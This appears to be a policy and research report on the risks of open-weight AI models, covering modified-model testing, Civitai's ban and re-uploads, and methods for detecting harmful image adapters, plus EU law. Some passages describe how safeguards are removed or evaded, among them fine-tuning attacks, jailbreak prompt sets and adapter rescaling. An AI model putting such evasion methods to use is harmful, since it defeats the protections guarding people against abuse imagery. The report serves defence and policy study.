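On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

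The version trained for hacking improved little and still performed worse than o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every exercise unless the team supplied hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and stopping too soon, which more training on hacking did not fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models but did not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The team had not given the competing open models the same training, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

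The study is less reassuring about absolute risk. The team had limited training data and used simple tools, and they say further training on the filtered biology documents might have improved the model more. They also warn developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes OpenAI's comparison as a moving target. It also objects that OpenAI relied on its own framework and decided without external oversight. SecureBio helped measure the model, but OpenAI alone decided what level of risk was acceptable. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

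### What other developers report

OpenAI's testing of deliberately modified versions of gpt-oss is still an exception. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of language models and six families of image and video models, and only the gpt-oss documentation described such tests.

The reports on image and video models contained very little about safeguards. The reports for FLUX and Alibaba's Wan had one to three sentences on filtering the training data for safety. Those for Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video did not mention safety filtering, tests of modified versions or release in stages. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may have taken a precaution without reporting it.

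Black Forest Labs has since published more than this for FLUX.2, but its outside test covered only the models as shipped.

Although the law prevents image developers from directly testing whether a model can be modified to produce child sexual abuse material, they could test other modifications. For example, a company could train its model on photographs of a consenting adult and measure how much effort it takes to produce a convincing likeness.

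Reporting on newer models is not much better. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none. Casper is an author of both reviews, so they are not fully independent.

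### The case for publishing

Supporters of open weights argue that releasing them has broad benefits, many of which are impossible without access to the weights. Research is the clearest example. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that most of the studies in its sample that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights, while researchers with closed models did almost nothing except write prompts. Once a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat an experiment on it. Safety filters can also block legitimate work, such as simulating abusive speech to study it.

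Open weights also reduce the cost of competing with large companies. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 language models would have cost about $6 million, based on 3.3 million processor hours at $1.80 each. A small company can start from the finished weights instead. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers without sending confidential records to anyone else.

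Users can adapt an open model to needs that its developer overlooked, such as a minority language or the traditional Korean clothing that Stable Diffusion XL could not draw. They can also change what the model refuses if they disagree with the developer. With a closed model, one company decides what the model refuses for everybody.

Tse and colleagues add that defenders can use open models to look for weaknesses in their own systems without depending on a few suppliers. Z.AI has a commercial interest in this position, but the argument does not depend on that interest. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that restrictions should be a last resort and require strong evidence. Closed developers control how people use their models, so they can comply more easily with uncertain liability and licensing rules. Rules meant to be neutral may therefore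 favour them.

Some of these benefits are smaller in practice than in theory. Kapoor and colleagues, who support much of this case, note that researchers often need the training data as well as the weights. They also say the economic benefits are largely undocumented and that open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of a few chip suppliers.

### The case for holding back

A developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back one it has released, so advocates of restraint conclude that uncertainty about a model's risks should count against release. Even Tse and colleagues, who favour openness, say developers should set more conservative capability limits for open models, because filters and monitoring can reduce some of the risk in a closed service.

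Many proposed defences against AI misuse also depend on keeping the weights private. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* examines defences proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and argues that nearly all of them fail for open models because they assume that bad actors do not have the weights.

The essay also lists loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system, among the dangers of open models. Tse and colleagues leave this out of their framework because they say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but they would add it if such evidence appeared. The disagreement is largely about whether a developer should wait for evidence of a harm that might be irreversible.

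There is less to dispute about weaker models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this passage but omit the condition about dangerous capability, which makes it sound like a broader endorsement.

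That condition is hard to apply to images. In 2022, people could already use Stable Diffusion to make intimate images of others without consent, although the model was far from dangerous in the sense that matters for biology. A threshold based on expert-level ability would therefore miss the main harm from image models.

Casper and colleagues say that releasing some models might enable severe misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

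### What governments have advised

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time. It recommended that the government collect evidence of emerging risks and prepare to act if they became serious enough. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable to openness, encouraging open models and leaving the decision about release to developers.

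Other official bodies have put more emphasis on common rules. Tse and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel considers shared risk thresholds urgent, and that TC260, a Chinese standards committee, recommends that developers and open-source communities define prohibited uses and security duties more clearly. However, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes several tiers of access, with the degree of openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment.

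### Releasing in stages

Releasing weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it by giving people more limited access first. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use for disinformation. Between February and November 2019, it published four versions in order of size, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It found no evidence of misuse during that time.

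*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends first offering a model through a closed or controlled service, instead of starting with the weights of a smaller model. Under this approach, the developer publishes the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm and it is sufficiently confident in how it manages the risks.

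Offering a model as a closed service first shows a developer how people misuse it through prompts, but reveals little about what they would do with the weights. A fine-tuning API can fill part of this gap. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using one as a stage before release would usually leave the training examples unrestricted, to observe realistic misuse while it can still change its plans. This stage would still not test steering or merging, and someone planning serious abuse has good reason to wait for the weights.

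More technical forms of partial access also have problems. A developer can keep some of a model's layers on its own servers, but attackers may be able to reconstruct them, and researchers do not yet know how hard this is for large models. Splitting the model this way also slows diffusion models, because the user's computer and the server must exchange data at every denoising step. Encryption that would let users run a model without reading its weights currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than Stable Diffusion's 860 million.

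Competition is also a reason not to wait, because if another company publishes an equivalent model during the trial period, the first company loses users without preventing much misuse.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a developer achieves by waiting to release weights depends partly on how soon others catch up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In May 2026, it estimated the gap at four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. In October 2026, Epoch put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

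Both sides of the debate can use these figures. If an open equivalent will appear in four months, withholding one model causes only a short delay. But governments and software companies can use those months to prepare, because a dangerous ability in a closed model is an early warning of what they may soon face from models that nobody can withdraw. Four months would not be enough for defenders who need a year.

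These estimates describe language models. Epoch AI also found that open models trailed by about seven months at understanding photographs of furniture assembly, but that test didn't measure image generation. Open image and video models sometimes rank first, as MiniMax's H3 did in one video ranking. The gap matters less for intimate imagery, because models from several years ago are already good enough to cause harm.

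### Keeping newer versions behind an API

Some companies publish the weights of one version of a model and sell access to the next. invideo's *Open Source Image Models* (2026), a vendor's guide from August, reports that Alibaba did this with its video models, with Wan 2.2 the last open version. Alibaba also published the weights of its Qwen-Image models through December 2025 but kept Qwen-Image-2.0 closed. This change may not have been permanent, since Black Forest Labs counted Qwen-Image 2.1 among the open models in its October 2026 comparison.

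The decision to release or withhold weights may have little to do with safety. A company can charge for every picture that its API generates, while people who run an open model at home pay it nothing. Publishing weights has commercial advantages too, since users may in effect do part of the company's product development. According to invideo, Alibaba took popular LoRA adapters that users had made for its Qwen image editor and merged them into a later official version.

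Keeping a successor closed gives the developer control over its new abilities, but not over the earlier release. People can still download Wan 2.2 and train it on new material, including outputs from the closed version if they can get enough of them.

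## Can harmful variants be found and removed once they circulate?

A hosting platform can delete a model from its own servers, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Deletion works best if the platform recognises a harmful variant soon after someone uploads it. Civitai removed a whole category of variants after users had been sharing them for more than two years.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

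Civitai at first let users share models that imitated real people, but did not let them post sexual pictures of those people on the site. Anyone could still download a model of an actress and make such pictures at home.

In May 2025, Civitai indicated that pressure from payment processors would force it to change its content rules. Later that month, it banned all models designed to depict real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company also cited new rules in the United States and Europe. 404 Media had been reporting on how people used Civitai's models to make sexual images of others without their consent.

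Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and by then users had already begun an organised effort to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models. Researchers had counted roughly 34,000 at the end of 2024. Users may have uploaded many more in early 2025, or Civitai may have searched more thoroughly than the researchers could.

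Wagner and Cetinic, who had studied the platform's listings, gave the reporter a list of the deleted models. It included each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that is the same for every exact copy. The reporter used the list to find more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them generic names such as "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not have turned them up. People located them through a separate index. The group behind the effort had hundreds of members and was still adding models when the article appeared.

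About a tenth of the deleted models were therefore publicly available again on one other platform. The share that survived somewhere is almost certainly higher, because this count excludes other sites and private copies.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its content policy prohibited sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent, but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Such models produce sexual images only when a user asks for them. A few of the re-uploaded models depicted a head of state, whom users might want to mock, but most depicted female celebrities. An ethics group at the company had named consent as one of its principles, but the company had not made it a rule for model uploads.

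### What the ban achieved

The payment companies could force Civitai to act without inspecting any models or judging which ones people were abusing, because Civitai depended on them for its income. The resulting rule was broad enough to cover harmless uses, such as the soccer memes that one of Kang and colleagues' interviewees had made. It applied only to Civitai, and the users who wanted to keep the models moved them to a company that was apparently not under the same pressure.

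The ban probably still reduced casual use. Before it, a visitor could look up a name on Civitai, see sample pictures and download the model from the same page. Afterwards, the visitor had to know that an archive existed and how to search it. 404 Media expected the change to make it significantly harder to create such images, at least for a time, but nobody has measured the effect. Users had already downloaded such models millions of times before the ban.

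Hugging Face could adopt the reporter's method with little effort, comparing its files with the same list of hashes to find every exact copy automatically. If platforms shared such lists, users could not simply upload a deleted file to another platform. But a hash identifies only files that someone has already examined, and even a trivial change to a file gives it a new hash. To recognise new or altered variants, a platform has to check what they do.

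In 2026, platforms still did little to find and remove harmful variants. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Civitai uses a form of concept erasure to keep its own image generator from producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but relies on users and outsiders to report harmful models. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) says moderation on such platforms depends heavily on the descriptions, tags and sample images that uploaders provide. If an uploader names a file "Test model", the name gives a moderator very little information about what the file does.

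### Examining an adapter without making pictures

Reviewers can find out what an uploaded adapter does by generating pictures with it, but this is slow because they have to guess suitable prompts and look at the results. There are also many adapters to check. Civitai alone has reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of new LoRA adapters in one month. The work can also distress reviewers, and in the United States and some other countries it is illegal even to attempt to generate child sexual abuse material.

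Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore developed Gaussian probing, which examines how an adapter changes a model's internal values. It has four steps:

1. Load the adapter into its base model and draw blocks of random noise, as if to generate pictures.
2. Run the denoising network on each block without choosing a prompt.
3. Record the values in selected layers at every step, and never decode the result into a picture.
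4. Average the recorded values and pass them to a classifier.

The average is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H(Δ; νⱼ, t)

Here Δ is the adapter, νⱼ is one of the m blocks of noise, t runs over the T denoising steps, and H is the set of recorded values. The classifier then learns flat boundaries from labelled examples, much like the one in InterFaceGAN, but between kinds of adapter instead of kinds of face. For Stable Diffusion, the team began with the bottleneck of the U-Net, where Kwon and colleagues had found directions for smiles and other attributes. FLUX.1-dev has no bottleneck, so they took layers from the beginning, middle and end of the transformer.

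The method doesn't generate pictures, but with 512 blocks and 30 steps it still runs the network 15,360 times for each adapter, about as many times as generating 512 pictures at 30 steps each would require. For the much larger FLUX model, the team used only four blocks, which takes 120 runs.

### What the classifier responds to

A simpler approach is to train a classifier directly on the adapter's weights. On about a thousand Stable Diffusion XL adapters from Civitai, this separated harmless adapters from adult ones as well as Gaussian probing did. But the classifier was largely responding to how people had trained the adapters. Adult adapters had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for harmless ones, and twice the median learning rate. Their weights therefore tended to be larger, and a classifier given only the overall size of each layer's change did about as well as one given the weights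 themselves.

An uploader can alter such features without changing what the adapter draws. To test this weakness, the team rescaled each adapter's changes to the model so that they were the same size in every layer. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen adult adapter above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). The weight-based classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

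In another experiment, the team trained 1,000 harmless and 1,000 adult adapters with randomly varied settings, and tested the classifiers on adapters from image collections not used to train the classifiers. The weight-based classifier did better than Gaussian probing on two of the three base models. The team attributes this to features of the image collections, because on those two models the weights also revealed which of two harmless collections an adapter came from. Gaussian probing could hardly tell such collections apart but still separated harmless adapters from adult ones. This supports the claim that it responds to content, though less clearly for Stable Diffusion XL, where it picked up both content and some differences between collections.

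### The test on abuse material

The main test compared adapters that offenders had made to generate child sexual abuse material with about 1,000 adapters from Civitai in the harmless and adult categories. Authorised organisations held the offenders' adapters. The researchers did not possess any of the abuse material or train such adapters themselves.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Correctly identified | Harmless adapters wrongly flagged as CSAM |
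|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.21% |

The classifier also flagged between 2 and 4 percent of the adult adapters. Some of these flags may be correct, since the adapters' creators could have included abuse material in the training images.

Catching every adapter is impressive, but the samples are small. A classifier that missed 15 percent of such adapters would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty, and one that missed about 4 percent would catch 74 out of 74 about as often. The adapters known to authorities may also be easier to recognise than those they have not found. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the results show that the categories are separable in their data, not that detection would be nearly perfect in use. They sensibly withheld details of the abuse adapters to avoid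 helping anyone find them, but this makes the result hard for others to check.

The method also covers only adapters trained directly on the forbidden material. It does not cover abuse that requires combining several adapters, each of which might pass detection on its own. The team tested one way of evading detection, the rescaling, and asks anyone who finds another to report it privately before publishing. They say organisations may begin using the method with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit whose staff took part in the research.

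### False alarms among 100,000 uploads

A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless files sounds accurate, but on a large platform most of the files it flags may be harmless. The share of flagged files that really are harmful is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of uploads that are harmful, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless uploads that it flags by mistake.

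Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters, and 100 of them are made to generate abuse material. This share is illustrative, since nobody knows the true one. If the classifier catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900, it produces 999 false alarms. A reviewer then has 1,099 flagged files, of which about one in eleven is harmful. The table shows how the result changes with the error rate and the number of harmful uploads.

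| Harmful uploads | Harmless uploads wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged files that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 999 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 4.21% | 4,206 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 1.0% |

If a platform automatically deleted every flagged file in the first case, it would remove ten harmless adapters for each harmful one and wrongly associate their creators with child abuse. The classifier would still be useful for deciding what to review, because it would reduce the number of files to examine from 100,000 to 1,099 while keeping all the harmful ones. At ten minutes per file, the review would take about 183 hours instead of nearly 17,000.

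A reviewer of this material may commit a crime by generating a picture to settle a doubtful case. The reviewer would have to rely instead on other evidence, such as the training labels stored in some files, the sample pictures, or the uploader's other models. But an uploader who expects an inspection can remove the labels.

### Finding out what an unlabelled adapter draws

Gaussian probing sorts adapters into categories that its developers chose in advance, so it would not reveal that a file called "Test model" draws a particular actress. Qiu and colleagues developed SCOPE for this problem. Given only an adapter and its base model, SCOPE searches for a prompt that brings out what the adapter learned.

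The search uses the structure of the adapter's weight change, ΔW. Each such matrix responds strongly to inputs along some directions and weakly to others. If v₁, v₂ and so on are these directions and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are their strengths, the size of the response to an input x is

‖ΔWx‖² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

Suppose σ₁ is 5 and σ₂ is 1. A unit-length input with components of 0.8 along v₁ and 0.6 along v₂ gives 25 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.36 = 16.36. A unit-length input entirely along v₂ gives only 1. Words whose vectors align with the strongest directions are therefore likely to be related to what the adapter was trained to draw.

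SCOPE first searches for prompts without generating any pictures. It scores words, fragments and common phrases by how well they match the two strongest directions in each layer it examines, combines them into prompts, then keeps and varies the best ones, repeating this for 100 rounds. Next, it generates pictures from a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter, using the same starting noise. It discards prompts for which the adapter makes the pictures less consistent, and favours those whose pictures with the adapter resemble each other but differ from the base model's. A reviewer receives the winning prompt and its pictures.

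The prompts the search finds can look like nonsense. For one adapter trained on a watercolour style, it returned a jumble of phrases about forests that included the word "watercolour". For another, trained on an invented person, it recovered both halves of the person's name.

The team used CLIP to measure how far the resulting pictures were from genuine examples of the adapter's subject, with 0 being a perfect match. For people and anime characters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SCOPE's average distance was 0.114. The best of four other methods that also started without knowing the subject reached 0.383, and a method that received example pictures reached 0.183. In another test, the team checked each adapter's pictures against its true subject and one wrong subject. Of the matches SCOPE reported, 98 percent were correct (precision), and it found 98 percent of the true matches (recall).

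That test had only one wrong subject per adapter, so it was much easier than picking out one person among thousands of similar-looking celebrities. Results were also worse when the creator had trained the adapter with a meaningless string instead of a name. The average distance for people rose from 0.129 to 0.252, though it stayed below 0.3, the team's cutoff for a match.

The team also trained adapters to weaken the pattern the search relies on. About 86 percent of them still drew their subject properly, and SCOPE failed on only 4 percent of those working adapters. This is encouraging, but the team designed both the method and the attempt to evade it, and the safeguards discussed earlier usually did worse when outsiders tested them.

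SCOPE currently works only on adapters for the older U-Net models. It looks for one main subject and may miss others. Qiu and colleagues did not test it on merged or compressed files or measure how long it takes, and they warn that failing to find a hidden subject is no evidence that an adapter is harmless. The last stage generates pictures, so a platform cannot lawfully use the whole method to look for child sexual abuse material where generating it is a crime.

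For models of real people, it could help a moderator learn whom a vaguely named file depicts. The pictures would not show whether that person had agreed, so the platform would still have to ask for proof of consent or ban all such models, as Civitai did.

### Editing an adapter before others download it

A platform can also change an adapter instead of deleting it. In *LoRAShield*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who shares an adapter for their own face or drawing style but doesn't want others to make sexual or violent pictures with it. Using Civitai's own generation service, the team produced pictures that broke the site's rules with other people's harmless adapters.

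With LoRAShield, the owner names an unwanted concept, such as nudity, and the platform edits the adapter so that this concept has the same effect as a safe one. In simplified form, the software looks for a new weight change ΔW′ that minimises

‖(W + αΔW′)c₁ − (W + αΔW)c₂‖² + η‖ΔW′ − ΔW‖²

W is a matrix in the base model, ΔW is the original adapter's change to it, and α is the adapter's strength. The vectors c₁ and c₂ represent the unwanted concept and a safe counterpart. The first term makes the edited model respond to the unwanted concept as the original model responds to the safe one. The second term keeps the edited adapter close to the original so that it can still draw the owner's subject, and η sets the weight of this term.

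Blocking a single word would be easy to get around, so a language model supplies five synonyms and five opposites. The software also adjusts the edit so that it holds up under small worst-case changes to the weights. Finally, it compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank. The edit needs no training pictures and takes about 14 seconds. At that speed, one processor could edit 100,000 adapters in about 16 days.

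In tests on two visual styles and three base models, pictures made with the original adapters scored between 0.28 and 0.74 on a nudity detector, while those made with the edited adapters scored between 0.02 and 0.13. The edited adapters mostly followed harmless prompts as well as before. They also resisted four collections of prompts designed to get around safeguards much better than the originals did.

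Chen and colleagues then combined an edited adapter with each of five others from Civitai. The most demanding test used an adapter that adjusts how much clothing a figure wears, and the score was 0.70 with the original adapter and 0.08 with the edited one. The other four combinations are less informative because they produced little nudity even with the original adapter (scores of 0.06 to 0.22).

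The team did not test the effect of training an edited adapter further. They argue that this would make the adapter worse at its original purpose, but in the earlier concept erasure experiments, even harmless fine-tuning often brought erased concepts back, so there is reason to doubt their argument. They also acknowledge that someone could train a new adapter on pictures made with the protected one.

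LoRAShield is designed for model owners who want its protection. In the cases behind Civitai's ban, the person depicted usually had no say in the model, and the uploader might have wanted it to produce sexual images. A platform could edit such uploads without the uploader's permission, but if it already knows that a model depicts someone without consent, it can delete the model instead. Either way, the uploader still has the unedited file.

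### Watermarks and model ancestry

When a variant appears under a new name, a developer or investigator may want to trace its origin. Casper and colleagues review several kinds of evidence that could help, which differ in what they can establish and how easily they can be lost.

| Method | What it can establish | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark added by the generating code | That an output came from software with the watermark switched on | A user who runs the model can switch it off |
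| Watermark in the weights | That a file is a particular model, or one particular copy of it | Retraining, merging or compressing the model can hide it |
| Ancestry test | That two models were not trained independently | Current methods struggle with mixed parents and different architectures |
| Proof of training | That a developer followed a stated process, such as leaving out certain data | The developer must take part, and the calculation is too expensive for large models |

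The two main ways to watermark a model's weights are to train the model to behave in a distinctive way that someone who knows what to look for can detect, and to add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. Detecting the noise requires access to the weights file, while the trained behavior may also show up in what the model produces. With either method, a stronger mark is easier to detect after someone modifies the model but more likely to affect how the model works.

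According to Casper and colleagues, tests suggest that current watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning and merging, which users routinely do without trying to hide anything. A missing watermark therefore does not show that a variant came from somewhere else. Some marks in the weights survive deliberate attempts to remove them much better, but they can still be lost when someone trains a new model to imitate the marked one.

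Ancestry tests need no preparation by the developer, so they can work on models released years ago. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's weights close to their starting values, and researchers have used this similarity to reconstruct family trees of models from the weights alone. Others have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A developer could use such a test to show that a company had built a product on the developer's model in breach of the licence.

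Comparing two models takes little compute, but comparing every pair on a platform with 100,000 models would take about 5 billion comparisons. Checking each model against 20 well-known base models would take only 2 million, but would not show which variants were derived from other variants. Merged models are a more basic problem. Casper and colleagues say existing methods mostly assume a single parent, yet many creators merge several models.

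Even if a test correctly shows that an abusive variant descends from Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identifies only the company that released the base model, not the person who retrained it. Thousands of harmless variants have the same base model, so ancestry alone doesn't show which ones are harmful. Developers have also shown little interest in publishing tracing tools. Casper and colleagues reviewed documentation for 16 model families and found no mention of methods for tracing a model after release.

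### Models that never reach a platform

All the screening methods need a file that someone has uploaded or handed over, so they miss models that people exchange only on dark-web forums or in private groups. Better screening on public sites may also push more people towards these groups, as Civitai's ban pushed some of its users to an archive.

Investigators who obtain a private file could still compare its hash with those of known models, use Gaussian probing to decide whether it needs urgent attention, and test which base model it came from. Suriyakumar and colleagues name child-safety organisations and regulators among the possible users of their method. None of this would remove the copies that other members of the group hold.

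If a developer gives a private model to 20 testers and watermarks each copy differently, it could in principle trace a leaked copy to the tester who received it, if the watermark survives. This does not work for a public release, because everyone downloads the same file.

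## What does the law ask of those who release, modify, host and use models?

The European Union regulates models directly through its 2024 AI Act. The United Kingdom and the United States mostly regulate what people do with models, especially making and sharing sexual images. Developers can add their own conditions through a licence. Enforcing nearly all of these rules depends on knowing who broke them.

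### Developers who release a model

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A company outside the EU can be a provider, and so can one that gives its model away in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market.

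The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler indicator based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only perform a narrow task, such as enlarging pictures, does not qualify, however much compute its training used. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

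Some older image models may fall below this line. Training the original Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor hours. If each processor performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total was

150,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁴ = 5.4 × 10²² FLOP

or about half the threshold. The Commission could still classify such a model as general-purpose if it turned out to be unusually versatile.

Publishing a model under a free and open-source licence exempts the provider from some of the duties.

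| Duty | Does the open-source exemption remove it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training and testing for regulators | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build the model into their products | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No |

The Commission reasons that a published model is already fairly transparent, but that its weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

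The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption either. The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence that bans commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies with many users to buy a separate licence. The licence for the Dev version of FLUX.2 restricts commercial use, so the model probably falls outside the exemption. A licence may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate.

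A provider may verify who its users are, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates by country. MiniMax refuses to offer its standard H3 licence to users in the EU, which would be hard to reconcile with that rule. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market altogether, the duties pass to any company that builds the model into a product and sells it there. MiniMax probably cannot rely on this, because it offers H3 through an API worldwide, and the Commission counts offering a model through an API as placing it on the market.

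These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model could end the official downloads, but every existing copy would still work.

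The basic duties don't require developers to test what users could turn their models into. The United States has no comparable federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the number the EU uses as an indicator that a model is general-purpose.

### People who modify a model

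Someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model. The European Commission considers them the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

A modifier who does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it may instead use a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. If a developer trained a model without systemic risk using 10²⁴ FLOP and published that figure, a modifier would become a provider at 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times the fallback. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a nonprofit's summary, lists the fixed thresholds without explaining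 that they are a fallback.

A modifier who crosses the threshold only has to document the changes, and the modifier's copyright policy and training data summary only have to cover the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models.

Almost nobody who trains an adapter comes anywhere near this. Suppose someone trains one for 15 minutes, the shortest time that Hawkins and colleagues found reported, on a card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second:

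15 × 60 × 10¹⁴ = 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

A third of 10²³ FLOP is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, some 370,000 times more. The same card would have to run continuously for more than ten years to reach it. Even training all 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai would have taken only about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at this rate, less than a tenth of the threshold for a single modifier.

The Commission set a high threshold so that not every act of fine-tuning would make somebody a provider. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission made the threshold relative because the same training data require more compute on a larger model. Few modifications may meet it today, but the Commission expects the number to grow. This is a sensible rule for deciding who should write technical documentation.

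Compute is a poor measure of the harm an adapter can do. An adapter that reproduces a private person's face adds almost nothing to a model's general abilities but can seriously harm that person. Compute is also a poor measure of the harm from removing safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks on their filtered language models took 34 processor hours, which at the speed assumed here is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/2,700 of the fallback threshold.

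The Commission has some room to act on small modifications, because the compute figure is only an indicator of a significant change. A person who removed the safeguards from a model with systemic risk might change that risk greatly with very little training. But the FAQ mentions only the compute figure, so someone who read it before making a small modification would not expect to be treated as a provider.

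Lowering the threshold would not help much. A threshold low enough to cover an adapter trained on images of an actress would also cover adapters for dogs, hanbok and watercolours, and would create hundreds of thousands of new providers. A rule aimed at harmful adapters has to depend on what the adapters are for.

### Makers of tools for sexual images

The EU added such a rule in 2026, though it was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the EU's member governments introduced it in March 2026, while the European Parliament put forward its own version. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico's reporting, connects the rule to the outrage after the chatbot Grok briefly let people on the social network X generate sexualised pictures of real people.

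The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act that has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Nobody may place such a system on the market, put it into service, or use it to make this material.

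The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons, images of people who are not identifiable, or partial nudity that does not reveal intimate parts. It also does not cover brightening an existing intimate picture, but it does cover editing one to reveal more.

A general image model can often produce such pictures, so the law needs some way to separate it from a "nudify" app. For companies that supply a system, the ban applies in two cases:

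1. Generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A model's capability alone is therefore not enough, as the law firm William Fry explains in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The firm adds that a supplier relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

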